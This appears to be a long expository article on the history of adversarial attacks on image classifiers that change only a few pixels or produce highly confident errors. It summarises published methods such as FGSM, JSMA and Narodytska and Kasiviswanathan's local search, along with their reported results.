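# Pixel-limited adversarial attacks and high-confidence misclassification: the history from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan onward

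## Misclassification, confidence and limits on changed pixels

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. Most of the research concerns images, and the altered image usually still looks to a person like what it shows. Two versions of the effect have drawn particular attention. A pixel-limited attack changes only a handful of pixels, though it may change each of them a great deal. In high-confidence misclassification, the classifier assigns a very high probability to its wrong answer. Researchers first studied the two separately. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (December 2016), showed that an attacker with no knowledge of a neural network's internals can find small sets of pixels that make the network err when changed. On ImageNet,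 a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they changed about 0.5% of an image's pixels on average.

### From logits to confidence

Before a neural network settles on a class, it computes a raw score for every class it knows. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

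p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. Suppose there are three classes, with logits 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 171.2, gives probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network outputs the first label. Its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chooses, is about 0.867. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities.

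The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit of any other class. The network misclassifies an image whenever the margin is negative. Suppose the two largest logits are 5 for the first class and 3 for the second. If the image belongs to the first class, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. If it belongs to the second, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, and the network has misclassified it.

Misclassification does not require high confidence. With two classes, the top label always has a probability of at least one half, but this minimum falls as classes are added. Among 1,000 classes, a label whose logit is 2 above each of the other 999 has a probability of e²/(e² + 999), or about 0.7%. It would need a lead of about 6.9 to reach one half, and about 8.8 to reach the 0.867 of the three-class example. Even a large negative margin does not guarantee high confidence. If the true class has a logit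 of 0 and two wrong classes have 10 and 9.9, the margin is −10, but the top label's probability is only about 0.52 because the two wrong classes split nearly all the probability. An attacker who wants a confident error has to raise one wrong label's logit well above all the others. The parameter κ controls the size of this lead in the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

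A network's confidence also doesn't have to match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, a well-calibrated network would get about 80 right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on unaltered photographs in 100 classes. A five-layer network of older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling, the correction that worked best on most of their datasets, divides all logits by one positive constant, which changes the confidence but not the label. For example, dividing logits of 5, 3 and 1 by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.867 to 0.665, and doubling the original logits raises it to 0.982.

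Carlini and Wagner found an extreme case of this in networks that had undergone defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks. The absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. The chosen label's probability was so close to 1 that the others mostly rounded to zero. The same 99% confidence can therefore reflect quite different leads in two networks, and a high figure is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the same network is on unaltered images.

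### What Szegedy and colleagues minimised

Inputs built to slip past a classifier are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and, in an early form, to 1988. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), who found them in deep image classifiers. They took an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

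minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. Solving this exactly is hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards l. They adjusted the weight to search for the smallest change that still produced l. For the minimisation they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based method that keeps every pixel value within its range.

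The search found a close, hard-to-see adversarial example for every image they tried. Their illustrations include altered photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, all labelled "ostrich". On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, a small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified every training image at an average distortion of 0.058 (the root-mean-square change per pixel). Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused it no errors. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. The digits altered to fool this network also caused errors in five other classifiers, at rates between 2% and 28.9%.

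The tables in that paper list distortions and error rates, but not confidences. The problem as posed also gives little reason to expect confident errors. At the exact minimum, the altered image lies on the boundary between l and another label, because otherwise a slightly smaller change would have been enough. The two labels tie there, so neither can have a probability above one half. An approximate search may overshoot the boundary, but nothing rewards it for doing so. Akhtar and Mian (2018) introduce the discovery in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* by remarking that the attacked networks report high confidence in the wrong label, but that claim has to rest on other experiments.

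Biggio and colleagues, working independently in 2013, had a different goal. According to NIST, they pushed a malicious input's score as far as possible towards "benign" to get errors of maximum confidence. Researchers have since used both minimum-distance attacks, which minimize the change needed to flip the label, and maximum-confidence attacks, which maximize confidence in the wrong label within a fixed limit on the change.

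### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Szegedy and colleagues' attack is targeted because they chose the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A stricter form, k-misclassification, requires the true label to drop out of the network's k highest-ranked labels. The goal greatly affects how many pixels an attack changes. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ImageNet network with 299-by-299-pixel inputs. Their pixel-limited attack always succeeded, but it changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label was allowed, 410 when the target was chosen at random, and 5,200 when the target was the label the network ranked least likely. A pixel count therefore means little unless the attack's goal is also given.

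Attackers also differ in how much they know about the network. In a white-box attack, they know its parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses these gradients to move all pixels by the same small amount in a single step. NIST notes that white-box attacks make strong assumptions and are mainly used to test a system against the worst case.

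A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the network's output. If the network returns probabilities, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can tell which changes help long before the label flips. For example, a drop in the true label's probability from 0.867 to 0.80 is progress. If the network returns only a label, the attacker cannot see that drop. NIST calls attacks under this restriction decision-based.

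Real attacks do not always fit these categories, and the term "black-box" in an abstract is only a first hint about what the attacker needed. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe one attack that needs only the label, and a stronger one that needs the probability of the true label and the ranking of the top labels, but not the remaining probabilities. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, call their search a black-box attack although it reads the logits, which few public services would provide. Logits also preserve differences that are lost when a probability rounds to 0 or 1.

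### Three ways to limit a change

Without a limit on how much the image can change, the problem is trivial, because an attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Most of the literature uses one of three limits.

- An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but each only slightly.
- An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may spread the change thinly or concentrate it.
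- An ℓ0 limit caps the number of entries that differ and ignores how much they differ. Pixel-limited attacks work under this limit, and the cap is the pixel budget.

The table compares three changes to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 colour values. One pixel is 0.098% of the image.

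| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixels changed | Colour values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 |
| Three black pixels turn pure red | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

The three changes are nearly the same size in ℓ2. In ℓ∞, the first is tiny and the other two are as large as possible, but by pixel count the first is larger than the other two. A network that withstands one kind of change may therefore fail on another. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue for testing with both ℓ0 and ℓ∞ limits, partly because a cap on the total amount of change doesn't restrict where the change goes. If the attacker can spread it freely, an amount of change that fits into a single pixel may produce an image that should not count as an adversarial example.

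Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms (ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) is a good model of human sight. A change to very few pixels can still be visible. In an example from Croce and Hein, the attack altered only 0.04% of the pixels, but they stand out because their colours are unrelated to their surroundings. Croce and Hein find the usual ℓ∞ attack unrealistic because it has to adjust every pixel, whereas they compare ℓ0 changes to failed pixels, dirt on a windscreen or a sticker on a refrigerator. Akhtar and Mian noted in 2018 that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits were more common than ℓ0 limits.

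A limit on the number of changed pixels is also hard to work with in practice, because gradients work on quantities that vary smoothly and a pixel count changes in whole numbers. The attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them, and the number of possible choices grows rapidly with the number of pixels. A 32 by 32 image contains 1,024 single pixels, 523,776 pairs and about 9.3 trillion sets of five, not counting the choice of colours. Pixel-limited attacks use shortcuts instead of checking every set, so the number of pixels changed in a successful attack is only an upper bound on the smallest number that would have worked.

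### Pixels or colour values

The last two rows of the table differ only in one column, which often causes confusion because "ℓ0 distance" can mean either the number of pixels that differ or the number of colour values that differ. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan use "coordinate" for one colour value at one location and "pixel" for all the coordinates at that location. Croce and Hein's formula counts a pixel once if any of its three values changes. Carlini and Wagner count the same way, but note that an earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues counts each colour separately, so one pixel can add 3 to the total. Carlini and Wagner do not consider this a meaningful model of an attacker, but they evaluated under both conventions to keep the comparison fair.

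Some software and papers also count colour values rather than whole pixels. The testing library *Foolbox* (2017) defined ℓ0 as the number of differing vector entries, which are colour values in a colour image. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) gives the share of "pixels" swapped in small colour photographs but treats red, green and blue separately, so the word "pixel" alone does not establish the unit.

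No fixed factor converts a count of changed colour values into a count of changed pixels. Thirty changed colour values may lie in as few as ten pixels or as many as thirty, and dividing by three is right only if the attack always changes all three colours of a pixel. A good attack that minimises the number of changed pixels will use all three, since changing the second and third colours doesn't raise the count. An attack that minimises the number of changed colour values may do better by altering one colour in each of many pixels. Because the two attacks minimise different quantities, a lower number from one is not evidence that it is better.

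The meaning of a pixel count also depends on image size. One pixel is 0.098% of a 32 by 32 image but only about 0.001% of a 299 by 299 one. Carlini and Wagner observed that their attack had to change about ten times as many pixels on ImageNet as on the MNIST digits. The ImageNet images had 114 times as many pixels, so the fraction changed was smaller.

An ℓ0 limit restricts how many pixels an attack changes, but not how much each one changes within its range. An attack may therefore be able to push an image further past the boundary between two labels without changing more pixels, whereas under an ℓ2 limit, going further uses up more of the allowance. A change to very few pixels could produce a barely wrong answer or a very confident one, so experiments need to measure both how few pixels are enough to make a network err and how confident it is in those errors.

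## Early white-box experiments: high confidence and few pixels as separate results

Confident errors and sparse changes first appeared in separate experiments. In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy) reported errors with an average confidence above 95%, but its attack changes every pixel. The same month, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported 99.99% confidence on images that had never been pictures of anything. Work on sparse changes goes back to 2006, and in November 2015 it produced an attack that made a network misclassify handwritten digits as other digits by changing about 4% of their pixels. Neither the 2006 study nor the 2015 study reported how confident the errors were.

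### One step for every pixel

To a first approximation, a small change to the image raises the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by each pixel's change times that pixel's gradient, added up over all pixels. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. FGSM takes exactly this step:

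x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.4, −0.02 and 0.1, and ε is 0.25. FGSM changes them by +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25, which is predicted to raise the loss by 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.13. The first pixel contributes 0.1 of this and the second only 0.005, though FGSM changes both by the same amount. A pixel-limited attack would change the first pixel and leave the second alone.

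With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, FGSM lowers that probability without specifying which wrong labels gain or how confident the error should be. But its step has a fixed length, so it can move the image well past the point where the label changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased the step size ε for one handwritten 4, the logits changed almost linearly, the wrong labels stayed stable over a wide range of ε, and the predictions eventually became extreme. They took this as support for their view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions.

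The table gives their error rates and confidences. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For these experiments, the data were rescaled so that a step of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

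| Network | Data | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random noise of ±ε | MNIST | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise up to ε | MNIST | 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, trained on FGSM examples | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
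| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 is large for MNIST, more than four times the average distortion of 0.058 that Szegedy and colleagues had needed. The paper defends it on the grounds that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

Error rate did not predict confidence in these results. The shallow softmax classifier got nearly everything wrong with moderate confidence, while the maxout network made fewer errors but with higher confidence. Training on a mixture of clean digits and FGSM examples removed most of the errors, but the remaining errors still had an average confidence of 81.4%. That figure and the 97.6% for ordinary maxout are averages over different sets of images, since each covers only the digits that network got wrong.

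The RBF network's 1.2% is on a different scale from the softmax confidences, because a softmax over ten classes always gives its top label at least 10%. The RBF network must be giving each class a separate probability, so that all ten can be close to zero at once. Goodfellow and colleagues count the sharp drop in the network's confidence when it is wrong as a kind of immunity. They report confidence on clean test images only for this network (60.6%), so a reader cannot tell how much the attack changed the confidence of the others.

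That baseline is missing for the maxout networks, but an experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that ordinary maxout was overconfident in general. Given 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned 98.35% of them a digit label with a probability above one half, at an average confidence of 92.8%. A network this confident on noise would probably be confident on most altered digits too, so some of the 97.6% probably reflects the network's general overconfidence rather than an effect of the attack.

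The early evidence for confident FGSM errors is thinner on ImageNet. The paper's illustration is a single photograph, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes as a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon after the attack. The step was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. Akhtar and Mian cite a later ImageNet test with error rates of about 63% to 69% for steps between 2 and 32 (presumably out of 255), but error rates don't measure whether the errors became more confident as the step grew. FGSM remained a common baseline, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared their own attack with it.

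### Images that started as noise

Nguyen and colleagues made confidence the objective. They searched for images that a trained network assigned to a chosen class with very high probability, and called them fooling images. They used two networks, a version of LeNet for MNIST digits and a version of AlexNet for ImageNet.

Their main method was an evolutionary search. For every class, it stores the image that has received the highest probability so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and runs the mutant through the network. The mutant replaces the stored image for each class in which it scores higher. The search uses only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients, so strictly speaking this part of the work was a score-based black-box experiment.

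They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the starting image is random noise and each pixel value mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small evolving network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repeated patterns. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits.

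ImageNet was harder. With the direct encoding, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the search reached at least 99% for 45 classes. With the indirect encoding, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many images reached 99.99%. The well-known figure is therefore typical for digits, but on ImageNet only the more successful images reached it. Results were worst for dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a pattern that raises the logit of one kind of spaniel tends to raise those of the others, which then receive part of the softmax probability.

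Their third method, gradient ascent, did require white-box access. It starts from the average of the ImageNet images plus a little noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the probability of the chosen class, and adjusts the pixels to raise that probability until it reaches 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable as well. When the researchers added a penalty that favours more natural-looking images, the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%.

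Unlike the FGSM results, these experiments have a baseline for confidence. On the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for the photographs it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. The median of 88.11% for the patterned images is therefore close to the median for correctly labelled photographs and far above the median for mislabelled ones.

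A fooling image, however, differs from a slightly altered photograph because the search for it starts from noise or an average of many pictures. The attacker therefore has no original label to overturn and no distance to keep small. The image also has no true class, so the margin is undefined. The network's mistake is to assign one of its labels, with great certainty, to an image that fits none of them, and an ordinary softmax classifier has no option to reject an input. In a diagram by Nguyen and colleagues, an altered photograph of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues made lies close to its original, just over a boundary, whereas a fooling image lies deep inside a class's region and far from any training image. The fooling-image experiments showed that regions of near-certainty exist and that a search can find them, but they were not designed to test whether a small change to a real photograph,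 or a change to a few pixels, could reach such a region.

The confidence was also partly specific to the network under attack. When the researchers showed the images to a second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights, the two networks agreed on the label in 64.4% of cases, but both were at least 99% confident in it in only 6.1% of cases. Retraining with an added class for fooling images lowered the median confidence on ImageNet from 88.1% to 11.7% in a fresh search, but on MNIST the search still reached a median of 99.15% after fourteen rounds of retraining.

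Goodfellow and colleagues responded that such an elaborate search was overkill, or perhaps necessary only on ImageNet. They took random noise and added one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, with aeroplanes the hardest class at 24.7%. However, their threshold for success was 50% confidence, far below 99.99%. Their result shows that fooling images take little computation to make, but it is weaker evidence that the same is true of extremely confident ones.

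### An adversary that deletes features

The idea of an adversary who can change only a limited number of input features is older. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) wanted classifiers that would still work if some features disappeared, such as when a few camera pixels die or spammers stop using a telltale word. They imagined an adversary that deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero.

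For a linear classifier with two classes, finding the worst deletion is easy. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so each feature contributes separately to the right answer. The adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If four features contribute 3, 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 4.5 and the classifier is right. Deleting the first feature leaves 1.5, and deleting the first two leaves −0.5, so the classifier is wrong. A deep network's output is not a sum of separate contributions like this, so later attackers had to search.

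Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier to stay accurate even after the most damaging deletion of pixels, and compared it with a standard support vector machine, a common linear classifier. They used twelve pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9, that were hard to tell apart with the standard method. They trained on 50 images per digit, tested on 300 images, and repeated the experiment with 20 random subsets of the data. Before testing, they deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels. Their classifier's error rate grew more slowly than the standard one's as more pixels were deleted.

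The deletions in the test were random, though. The adversary that picks the most damaging pixels appears only in the training procedure. Most pixels in an MNIST image are already zero, so many random deletions change nothing. The error rates therefore don't measure how often an attack would succeed or how few pixels a deliberate attacker would have needed.

The paper illustrates the deliberate adversary with three digits, each with 50 pixels deleted (about 6% of the image). In the first, the deletions make a 5 look as much as possible like a 3. People would see the change in the digit too, so it is a poor example of an image that fools only the machine.

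The researchers reported how often the classifiers were wrong, but not the scores after deliberate deletion, which would have measured sparsity and something close to confidence together. A support vector machine's score is not a probability, but a more negative score corresponds to a worse error. The adversary maximises a loss that keeps growing as the score gets worse, so it seeks the worst possible error within a fixed number of deletions.

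### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) applied the limit on changed pixels to attacks on deep networks. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) requires knowledge of the network's structure and weights, but not of its training data. The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong class the network should output. It works as follows on a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale digit.

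1. Compute the forward derivative (in mathematical terms, the Jacobian), which holds the slope of every output with respect to every pixel. With 784 pixels and ten digits, this comes to 7,840 numbers. FGSM uses the gradient of one quantity, the loss. The forward derivative keeps the classes apart, so the attacker can see which pixels raise the target and which ones lower its rivals.
2. Turn these slopes into a saliency map, a score for each pixel. Let α be the slope of the target's output and β the sum of the slopes of all the other outputs. If α is positive and β is negative, the score is α · |β|. Otherwise it is zero.
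3. Apply the same rule to pairs of pixels, adding up the two values of α and the two values of β, and choose the pair with the highest score.
4. Set both pixels to their maximum value and take them out of the search.
5. Stop if the network now outputs the target label or if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels. If neither is the case, return to the first step with the altered image.

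The method searches over pairs because very few single pixels pass the test in the second step. In the example that Papernot and colleagues give, one pixel has an α of 5 but a β of 0.1, and another has an α of −0.5 and a β of −6. Each fails alone, but together they pass with an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. Searching pairs takes more computation, since 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, and larger groups would take even more.

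The attack never undoes a change, so a pixel altered in the first round counts towards the total even if later changes make it unnecessary.

For the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked one network, a LeNet variant with a test accuracy of 99.41%. They took 10,000 digits each from the training, validation and test portions of MNIST and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They limited changes to 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 rounds of two pixels each, after finding that a higher limit hardly raised the success rate. The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. The average over all attempts was 4.44%, because the failed attempts had reached the limit.

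The number of changed pixels varied widely around the average. Among 90 altered digits that the paper displays, one for each combination of original and target, the changes ranged from 0.26% of the image (2 pixels) to 13.78% (108 pixels). Digits were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. The success rate fell to 64.7% when the researchers darkened pixels instead of brightening them. In an online test, people correctly read about 90% of the altered digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed (112 of 784), compared with 95.3% of the unaltered ones.

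These results are good evidence that sparse changes can produce targeted errors in a digit classifier. However, they came from one small network and small greyscale images, and Papernot and colleagues could only say that they had no reason to expect worse results on larger networks. Carlini and Wagner later claimed that theirs was the first published attack limited by pixel count to achieve targeted errors on ImageNet.

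JSMA changes pixels in pairs and stops as soon as the target label ranks first, so it does not try to make the network more confident in the error. The researchers mention that larger changes in brightness led to more confident errors, but give no numbers. They also tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult cases needed more pixels to leave the original label, but from there were about as far from the target as other cases. They connect this to the network being surer of some digits than of others, which suggests that high initial confidence in the right answer raised the number of pixels needed.

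Two side experiments come closer to combining few changes with strong outputs. One uses a toy network with two inputs that has learned the logical AND function. Raising one input from 0.37 to 0.43 while the other stays at 1 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95, so a tiny change to a single feature yields a confident error, though that feature is half of the network's input. In the other, Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a completely black image, a sparse version of the fooling-image experiments. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the attack produced digits that a person can clearly recognise, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had obtained static on MNIST.

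### Four goals, and none for a confident error

Papernot and colleagues also sorted attacks by what the attacker wants. Their list has four goals:

- confidence reduction, which lowers the network's confidence in its answer and makes the class ambiguous;
- misclassification, which changes the label to any other label;
- targeted misclassification, which produces an input that receives a chosen label, whatever that input looks like;
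- source/target misclassification, which makes a particular existing input receive a chosen label.

They place the altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues under the last goal, along with their own digits. They place fooling images under targeted misclassification because these are not made by altering an original image.

The list mentions confidence only as something to reduce. None of the goals specifies how negative the margin should become or how much probability the wrong label should receive. An attack meets the goal whether the wrong label wins with little more than 10% of the probability or with 99.99%. Biggio and colleagues had already aimed for maximum-confidence errors in 2013, but someone who evaluated an attack against this list would have had no reason to record the wrong label's confidence.

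### How confident JSMA's errors turned out to be

Three years later, Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, ran several versions of JSMA and recorded the entropy of the network's output after each successful attack. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the labels. With natural logarithms, it is zero when one label has all the probability, 0.69 for an even split between two labels, and 2.30 for an even split among ten. If the top label of ten has 99%, the entropy can't exceed about 0.08.

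Wiyatno and Xu compared networks trained by distillation at a temperature of 1, which offers no protection, with networks trained at 100, the defensive setting. On the unprotected MNIST network, a version of JSMA that uses the probabilities always succeeded, changing 17.9 pixels on average and leaving an average entropy of 0.79. A version that uses the logits also always succeeded, but it changed 52.0 pixels and left an entropy of 0.60. The 17.9 is lower than the 32 reported in 2015 partly because Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each digit. Papernot and colleagues describe taking their derivatives from the layer just before the softmax, so it is unclear which version is closer to the original experiment. In both versions, the average entropy is far too high for near-certain errors to have been typical, though some may have been near-certain.

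On the defended network, the version of the attack that follows the probabilities almost never worked. The version that follows the logits succeeded every time and changed an average of 37.1 pixels, fewer than on the unprotected network. The entropy was 0.01, meaning almost all the probability was on the wrong label, even though the attack did not aim for high confidence. Defensive distillation produces the very large logits that Carlini and Wagner measured. At that scale, changing the last pair of pixels can move the network from near-certainty in one label to near-certainty in another.

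## Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack using only the network's outputs

FGSM and JSMA both need the network's gradients. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan instead worked by trial and error, changing a pixel, running the image through the network and checking how the output changed. They also recorded the network's confidence in the resulting errors, so their tables give the number of changed pixels and the confidence for the same attacked images.

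The work exists in two versions. The December 2016 preprint begins with experiments on randomly chosen pixels and later compares the pixels the attack chooses with those the network is most sensitive to. The second version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, appeared in July 2017 at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. It drops both parts and adds targeted attacks. The main attack, LocSearchAdv, and the results comparing it with FGSM are the same in both versions.

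Earlier in 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked deep networks without access to their internals. They used the target network's outputs to train a substitute network, attacked the substitute with white-box methods, and relied on the target to misclassify the altered images too. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan query the target directly, so they don't have to train a substitute or rely on its errors carrying over to the target.

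### Pixels picked at random

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. A critical set is a set of pixels that causes misclassification when all of them are changed together. Their experiments use only images that the network originally classifies correctly, because every pixel in a misclassified image would count as critical.

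The definition allows any new colour for the pixel, but the experiments test only one kind of change. Networks usually receive normalised images, in which some colour values are negative and others positive. The attack replaces each of the pixel's positive colour values with p and each negative one with −p. Whether a pixel passes the test therefore depends on p, and a pixel that fails might still have made the network misclassify the image in another colour.

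RandAdv, the simpler of the two attacks, picks a pixel at random, changes it in this way and checks whether the label is now wrong. It does this U times, always starting from the original image, and returns the fraction of picks that were critical. It needs only the label from the network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set U to half the number of pixels in the image (512 for CIFAR-10). They drew 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of 96 by 96 pixels). They tried p values of 1, 5, 10 and 100.

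Critical pixels became more common as p grew. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of randomly picked pixels were critical on average. MNIST and STL-10 had fewer. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that this is because most MNIST pixels belong to the background and one pixel matters less in STL-10's larger images. Even if only 1% of an image's pixels are critical, 512 random picks will include at least one of them 99.4% of the time.

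The 80% figure comes from setting p = 100, which is far outside the range that normalised pixel values usually cover. No ordinary image file could contain such a pixel, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that some of their pixel values fall outside the valid range. On CIFAR-10, changing a pixel's three colour values by about 100 each gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 173. The FGSM attack in the same paper changes all 3,072 values by 0.2, for a length of about 11. The one-pixel change is therefore about 16 times as large in ℓ2, which makes the network's failure less surprising.

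The results at p = 1 are more relevant to real images. The preprint shows two CIFAR-10 photographs in which changing one pixel at this setting makes the network classify an automobile as a truck and a cat as a dog. The changed pixel is often not visible. A later version of RandAdv in AdverTorch, an attack library from the Royal Bank of Canada, uses only valid pixel values. According to the code in Gemfury's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py*, a copy on a site that hosts software packages, it sets each chosen pixel first to the lowest valid value in every colour and then to the highest.

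For ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of each 224 by 224 input image, instead of single pixels. They tried up to 5,000 random sets per image, with larger values of p than before. Again, larger values made critical sets more common and easier to find. These experiments show that a network can depend heavily on a few pixels, but an attacker restricted to valid colours has to choose the pixels more carefully.

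### The local search

LocSearchAdv chooses pixels by measuring their effect on the probability of the true label. It works in rounds:

1. Pick 10% of the pixel locations at random. In a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 102 candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a trial copy of the current image in which only that pixel changes, to p or −p as in RandAdv. Run the copy through the network and note the probability of the true label.
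3. Choose the t pixels whose trial copies gave the true label the lowest probability.
4. Change those t pixels in the current image. The attack multiplies each of their colour values by r and wraps the result around if it leaves the valid range.
5. Run the changed image through the network. If the true label is no longer among the k highest-ranked labels, the attack has succeeded and stops.
6. Otherwise, draw a square around each of the t pixels, reaching d pixels in every direction. The locations inside these squares are the next round's candidates. Return to step 2, and give up after R rounds.

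The experiments used t = 5, d = 5, R = 150 and r = 1.5. After changing a pixel, the attack does not change it again for the next 30 rounds. During the search, the attack raises p if the true label still has a probability close to one in the chosen trial copies, and lowers p if the average probability is low, for example below 0.3.

The stopping test in step 5 checks for what Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call k-misclassification. Suppose a network gives four labels the probabilities 0.25, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. If the third label is the true one, two labels rank above it, so the network has 2-misclassified the image but not 3-misclassified it. Values of k above 1 matter because researchers often judge ImageNet classifiers on whether the true label is anywhere in a short list of top guesses. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan believed that their attack was the first on deep networks to achieve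 k-misclassification for such values.

The attack changes up to five pixels per round for at most 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels. That is 1.5% of an ImageNet image but 73% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit barely constrains the attack on CIFAR-10. The attack is sparse on small images because it usually succeeds early, and when it fails on them, the pixel limit is probably not the reason.

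A square that reaches five pixels in every direction covers 121 locations, about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.24% of an ImageNet image. On ImageNet, each round after the first therefore searches at most 1.2% of the image, close to the five pixels the attack has just changed. The random sample in the first round largely determines where the search begins, and the search can move away from there only gradually.

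The trial in step 2 sets a colour value to p or −p, while the change in step 4 multiplies it by 1.5. The trial therefore measures how sensitive the network is to a pixel, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe as an implicit approximation of the gradient, but it doesn't test the change the attack makes. The attack also doesn't check whether the five changes together lowered the true label's probability, and it never returns to an earlier image if they raised it.

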